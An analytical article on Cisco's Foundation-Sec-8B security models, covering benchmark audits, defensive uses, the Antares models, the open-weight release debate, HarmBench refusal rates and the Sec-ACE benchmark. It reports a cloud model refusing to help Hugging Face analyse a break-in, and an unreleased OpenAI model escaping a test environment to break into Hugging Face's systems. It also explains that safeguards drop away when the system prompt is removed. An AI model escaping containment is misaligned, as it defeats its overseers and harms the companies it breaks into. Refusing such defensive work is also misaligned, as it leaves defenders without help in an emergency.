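No independent test of Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning seems to have appeared, so its scores all come from Cisco. Outside researchers have tested the base and chat versions.

Berriche and colleagues, at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, list Instruct as a model they audited, but they cite the report on the reasoning version. They ran each benchmark with its original prompts and scoring, then again with a standard set-up in which GPT-5.4 picked out the final answer from each response and compared it with the correct one.

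| Test of Instruct | Cisco's score | Audit, original scoring | Audit, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-RCM | 69.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| CTIBench-MCQA | 64.4 | 32.9 | 56.4 |
| CyberMetric-500 | 83.0 | 1.0 | 85.2 |
| SecBench | 68.5 | 67.0 | 70.9 |

The 1.0% score on CyberMetric came from a placeholder in the prompt that led the model to return mostly empty answers. Removing the placeholder restored a normal score. The MCQA score stayed eight points below Cisco's even in the standard set-up, and the audit does not explain the gap. The RCM results are almost identical to Cisco's, so another laboratory has reproduced Instruct's best result.

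Other models did better on RCM, however. RedSage-Qwen3, a security model of the same size, scored 75.7% in the standard set-up. GPT-5.4 scored 74.2%.

The audit also covered AthenaBench, whose version of the CVE-to-CWE task has 2,000 items. According to *Minerva* (2026), a paper on training another security model, that task emphasises entries from 2025. Instruct's score fell from 69.4% on the older CTIBench items to 60.5% on AthenaBench, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 63.1% to 61.0%. Instruct therefore led by 6.3 points on the older items but trailed by half a point on AthenaBench.

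Memorised answers to older items could explain part of that change. Llama's CTIBench score may also have been too low, since Berriche and colleagues reproduce a case in which it named the right CWE, contradicted itself repeatedly and never gave a final answer. In Cisco's own figures, the lead on RCM is smaller, at 2.0 points, and falls to 0.9 on CWE-Prediction. In both sets of results, the two models are roughly level on newer vulnerabilities, at about 61%, which is a good result for a model with less than an eighth of Llama's parameters.

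*RedSage* reports tests of the base model and Instruct on nine security measures. The researchers were comparing them with their own competing model, so they had an interest in the outcome. The base model averaged 76.9% and Instruct 75.4%. Instruct beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct overall, which supports Cisco's claim that its training helped.

But Qwen3-8B-Base, a model of the same size with no special security training, averaged 80.8%. Cisco's results help explain how both findings can be true. The chat version of Qwen3-8B scored 83.5% on SecBench, 11 points above Cisco's reasoning version, but only 54.2% on RCM, 21 points below it. A stronger general model was a better starting point for broad security knowledge than Llama further trained on security text.

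## Defensive uses and the risk of misuse

Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B for people who defend computer systems, but anyone can download it. In April 2025, Kassianik and colleagues described three areas in which the model was "currently being piloted or deployed", in some cases after further training for the task.

### Three uses for defenders

One use is in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. Suppose a laptop sets off three alerts in ten minutes, for a login from a new country, an unknown program and a large upload. An analyst would normally have to use several tools to work out what happened. The model is meant to turn the alerts into one case note, with a timeline and the accounts and machines involved. Kassianik and colleagues write that this shortens triage and lets analysts handle more alerts more accurately,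 but they give no figures.

Another area is proactive defence, which means preparing for attacks. The model identifies the ATT&CK techniques described in reports of past attacks. If a report describes intruders searching a Linux machine's memory for passwords, the model should return T1003.007, the number for that technique in the ATT&CK catalogue. The security team can then check whether it would detect that technique on its own machines.

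Foundation AI fine-tuned the model for this task, and in internal tests it beat Llama 3.1 8B by over 10%. Kassianik and colleagues credit the security text in its training data. That may be right, but they do not say whether Llama received the same fine-tuning. If it did not, some of the gain came from the fine-tuning. They also do not report the scores or the number of test items, and the 10% could be percentage points or a relative gain.

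The remaining area is engineering, where the model checks configurations and security policies. For example, an engineer could paste in the settings of a cloud storage service and ask whether they follow good practice. If the settings let anyone on the internet read the files, the model should point that out. It can also judge whether the evidence a team submits meets a compliance rule.

Kassianik and colleagues describe the SOC work as being at the pilot stage and say that teams were already using the model in the other two areas. They name no customers and report no measured results. They thank Cisco's Security & Trust Organization for help in finding and validating uses, so the pilots were probably inside Cisco.

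The best evidence of real use comes from the report on the reasoning version, in which Yang and colleagues thank Cisco's incident-response team for its part in the "adoption of the model in real-world use cases". They also thank SURGe, a research team at Splunk, for continuous feedback on the model's performance. Splunk, which Cisco bought in 2024, makes software for searching and monitoring machine data. The feedback shows that Splunk's researchers tried the model, which is weaker evidence than a deployment.

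Other uses were only proposals. Kassianik and colleagues listed coding tasks and work with software tools as future directions. Yang and colleagues recommended the reasoning version for investigating incidents and writing threat reports, based on its scores in general tests rather than a trial with analysts.

### Antares: smaller models for one task

In July 2026, Foundation AI released two smaller models called Antares, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco releases Antares, open-weight small models for locating code vulnerabilities* (2026). They have 350 million and 1 billion parameters, so the larger is an eighth the size of Foundation-Sec-8B. Mazi's *Antares* (2026) mentions a 3-billion-parameter version that was due to follow.

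Antares models have a single task, finding the files in a codebase that are most likely to contain a given type of weakness. The user supplies a description of the weakness, usually a CWE. The model then explores the code through an interface like a command line, reading files and looking elsewhere when the evidence suggests it. It returns a ranked list of files and a record of its search.

Cisco's Antares models do not write patches or general-purpose code, according to iMasters' *Cisco libera Antares em código aberto e mira a caça a vulnerabilidades* (2026). A reviewer still has to open the files and decide whether the flaw is real. *思科推輕量級 AI 模型 Antares 強化程式碼資安* (葉, 2026) reports that Cisco presents Antares as help with the first sorting of possible flaws, not as a replacement for expert judgement.

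Kassianik and colleagues left coding and tool use for future work and hoped to build a larger model. With Antares, Foundation AI worked on coding and tool use but made the model smaller. This choice fits Foundation-Sec-8B's benchmark results, which improved greatly for matching CVEs to CWEs but hardly at all for broad security knowledge. If extra training mostly teaches a small model particular skills, it makes sense to pick one skill and train an even smaller model for it.

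Cisco claims that Antares beats Gemini and GPT-class systems at this task (Constantin, 2026, *Cisco’s tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini*). Cisco also created the 500-item benchmark that it released with the models, so an outside test would be worth having. Antares costs 172 times less than large language models, by 葉's figures, so a team could afford to run it every time a programmer changes the code.

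A list of suspect files is also useful to an attacker, at least when the code is public. iMasters reports that people must request the weights from Cisco, although the licence is the permissive Apache 2.0. Cisco therefore knows who asked for the weights, but the licence allows recipients to pass copies on.

### The case for releasing the weights

Cisco argues that the model should be openly released because serious attackers can train their own anyway, as Kassianik and colleagues point out, while refusals and privacy rules hold defenders back. If that is right, withholding the model would greatly hinder defenders while doing little to stop attackers.

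Bianco (2026) supports this argument with a recent case in *The safety penalty*. Bianco writes for Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, and Yang and colleagues thank Bianco for feedback, so this is not an independent view. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help analyse the break-in, but the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

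The case shows that refusals can hurt defenders in an emergency, but whether it supports releasing a model like Foundation-Sec-8B is less clear. Hugging Face turned to a far larger general model, and Bianco argues that defenders need AI "at least on par with that of their adversaries", a standard an 8-billion-parameter model does not meet in 2026. Foundation-Sec-8B's stronger advantages are privacy and cost.

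### The case against

Some of what makes the model useful to defenders would also make it useful to attackers. Cisco included red-team playbooks in the training data, and Foundation AI gave extra weight to text on attackers' techniques. Kassianik and colleagues also list simulating attackers among the model's uses. In one such task, the model reads an inventory of an organisation's machines and settings and suggests paths an intruder could take. These suggestions would help a defender close those paths, but could also help an intruder who had stolen the inventory choose one.

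Cisco also gave up control over the model by releasing its weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor for abuse and close accounts. Bianco writes that when AI companies banned state-sponsored groups from their services, the groups moved to models on their own machines. AI companies can't monitor those machines or take the models back. If Cisco found a serious danger in Foundation-Sec-8B, it could delete its own page for the model, but other people have already published copies.

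Cisco's argument about serious attackers also does not address less capable ones. A group that can train its own model gains little from a free one, but many attackers lack the money and skill to do so, and a free security model could help them most. The argument for release therefore depends on how much the model adds to what these attackers can already download.

### What the model adds for an attacker

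Attackers could already use Llama 3.1 8B for free. Foundation-Sec-8B is much better than that model at naming the type of weakness behind a known flaw, but this is mainly a classification task. Exploiting a flaw takes other skills, such as writing working code, and Kassianik and colleagues say they did not design or optimise Foundation-Sec-8B for coding.

Attackers also had other free models. WhiteRabbitNeo, which its developers tuned for offensive security and deliberately left uncensored, was available in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters before Cisco's first release. Weerawardhena and colleagues compared its successor, DeepHat, with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. DeepHat scored 2.8 points lower on matching CVEs to CWEs and the same on the multiple-choice part of CTIBench. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 95.0% to Instruct's 84.3%. So someone who wanted help with attack code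 could already use a model that was better at programming and meant not to refuse. By August 2026, according to Bianco, attackers could also use much stronger open models with few restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

All this suggests that Foundation-Sec-8B adds little for attackers, but Foundation AI did not test this directly. CyberSecEval 3, part of the Purple Llama suite, would have been a suitable test. It covers eight kinds of risk, including autonomous attacks and spear phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person). Kassianik and colleagues left it out because they considered it a measure of a model's robustness, not its knowledge of security.

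That was a reasonable choice for a report about knowledge, and a base model would have been awkward to test this way. That difficulty doesn't apply to the later versions, which follow instructions, but their security benchmarks again test facts, classifications and severity ratings. Running CyberSecEval 3 on Instruct and on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would have shown whether the security training made the model better at attacking.

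The base model may matter more here than its own scores suggest. Cisco released it because it expected a model trained on security text to be a better starting point for further training, and the result on ATT&CK techniques is some evidence for that. If the advantage holds for defensive tasks, it may also hold for offensive ones, but none of Cisco's published tests measured this.

### Refusals and HarmBench

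Foundation AI tested how often the later models refuse harmful requests using HarmBench, a set of such requests that covers malware as well as fraud, hate speech, self-harm and other subjects. A model passes an item if it refuses or answers safely. Weerawardhena and colleagues reported that Instruct passed 92% of 400 items, or 99% when they added Llama Guard, a separate Meta model that checks both the user's requests and the answers.

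Yang and colleagues later ran the test on several versions, again with 400 items. The counts of failures follow from their percentages.

| Model and protection | Passed | Items failed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.75% | 149 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, default system prompt | 95.00% | 20 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, no system prompt | 54.25% | 183 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, with system prompt | 93.00% | 28 |
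| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, with system prompt and Llama Guard | 98.25% | 7 |

The change in Instruct's score from 92% to 95% is small enough to be due to chance. The reasoning version failed more than six times as many items without the standing instructions in its system prompt, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Without a system prompt, the reasoning version also scored 8.5 points worse than Meta's chat model. The gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably real. One likely reason is that Foundation AI started from the base version of Llama, which Meta had not yet trained to refuse requests. The team included some safety examples in its training data, but Yang and colleagues say that neither Instruct nor the reasoning version went through dedicated safety training.

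Instruct's 95% looks much better than Llama's 62.75%, but the comparison may not be fair because Yang and colleagues tested Instruct with its default system prompt and mention none for Llama. They did not test Instruct without it, so it is unclear how much of the model's caution comes from training. If Instruct behaves like the reasoning version, most of that caution would disappear without the prompt.

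Whoever runs the model controls the system prompt and can add a filter. If a bank sets up Instruct for its analysts, an analyst with bad intentions has to work within the bank's prompt and any filter it adds. An attacker who downloads the weights has the same control as the bank. Weerawardhena and colleagues state that users can change or override the prompt, and Llama Guard is optional. For an attacker with a private copy of the reasoning version, 54.25% is therefore a better guide than 98.25%. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove safeguards that came from its training.

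However, these protections inconvenience honest users. Llama Guard also has eight billion parameters, so running it alongside Foundation-Sec-8B takes about twice the memory, which is awkward for a product whose appeal is its small size. A filter may also block legitimate work, such as explaining a piece of malware, which was Cisco's complaint about commercial models. The protections are still worth having because they stop careless use and abuse by people inside an organisation, but they do much less to stop the attackers who worry critics of open release.

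HarmBench also does not measure how dangerous the failures are. A small model may agree to write malware but produce code that does not work. Yang and colleagues did not test the base model.

### Restricted models in 2026

While Cisco was publishing small models, the leading laboratories began restricting access to their strongest ones in early 2026 because of the security risks, according to *AI-Powered Cyberattack Defense* (2026), Cisco's guide for its customers. They made exceptions for some companies, including Cisco, which worked with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview and gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In November, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that Cisco would build Mythos into one of its security products.

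In the guide, Cisco warns that wide access to such abilities would probably bring "a dramatic lowering in the skill floor" for some kinds of attack. More people could find and exploit flaws, and common criminals could run larger operations. The argument Kassianik and colleagues made in 2025 leaves out these less capable attackers.

Cisco's two positions are consistent because the models differ so much in strength. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute had built. Nothing in the published results for Foundation-Sec-8B suggests a similar ability.

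This also means that Cisco's case for open release depends on the model being weak. Publishing the weights of a model that could break into a company unaided would be much harder to justify, even if defenders wanted one just as much. But restricting access favours firms like Cisco over the small security teams that Foundation-Sec-8B and Antares are supposed to help.

### Sec-ACE

On 2 December 2026, Foundation AI released Sec-ACE, a benchmark that could answer some of these questions. Its 1,294 tasks cover both attack and defence, and require an AI agent to do security work with real tools. Yang and Karbasi (2026) contrast this with older benchmarks that test whether a model knows the right answer. Most of the tests Foundation AI had used for its own models fit this description of older benchmarks.

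The attack tasks consist of 850 puzzles from hacking contests and 229 tasks in live, vulnerable systems. The defence tasks include 37 investigations with 325 scored questions, many of them close to the daily work of a security operations centre (SOC). Another 178 tasks require the agent to repair real flaws.

Cisco tested 28 models, and none led in every category. *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber solved 78.9% of the contest puzzles and 86.9% of the live tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on investigations, at 76.6%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on repairs, at 74.7%. The cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 63.4% of the contest puzzles at about six cents each. An attacker with access to a model like that would have little reason to use an 8-billion-parameter model except to avoid monitoring.

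Yang and Karbasi's results also complicate the complaint about refusals. Ten of the 28 models have no attack scores, in eight cases because their providers refused such tasks or do not serve them. Those ten models have seven of the eight best defence scores. Strict rules about attacks evidently do not stop a model from being very good at investigating them. But the restricted models may be the strongest ones anyway, and a benchmark cannot rule out a badly timed refusal like the one at Hugging Face.

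It is not clear whether Cisco tested any Foundation-Sec model on Sec-ACE. None appears among the scores that Antipov reports or in 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), but both focus on the leading models. A low score would not be surprising, since Kassianik and colleagues had left tool use for future work. Testing Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same tasks would still be worthwhile, because it would measure how much the security training helps both defenders and attackers.
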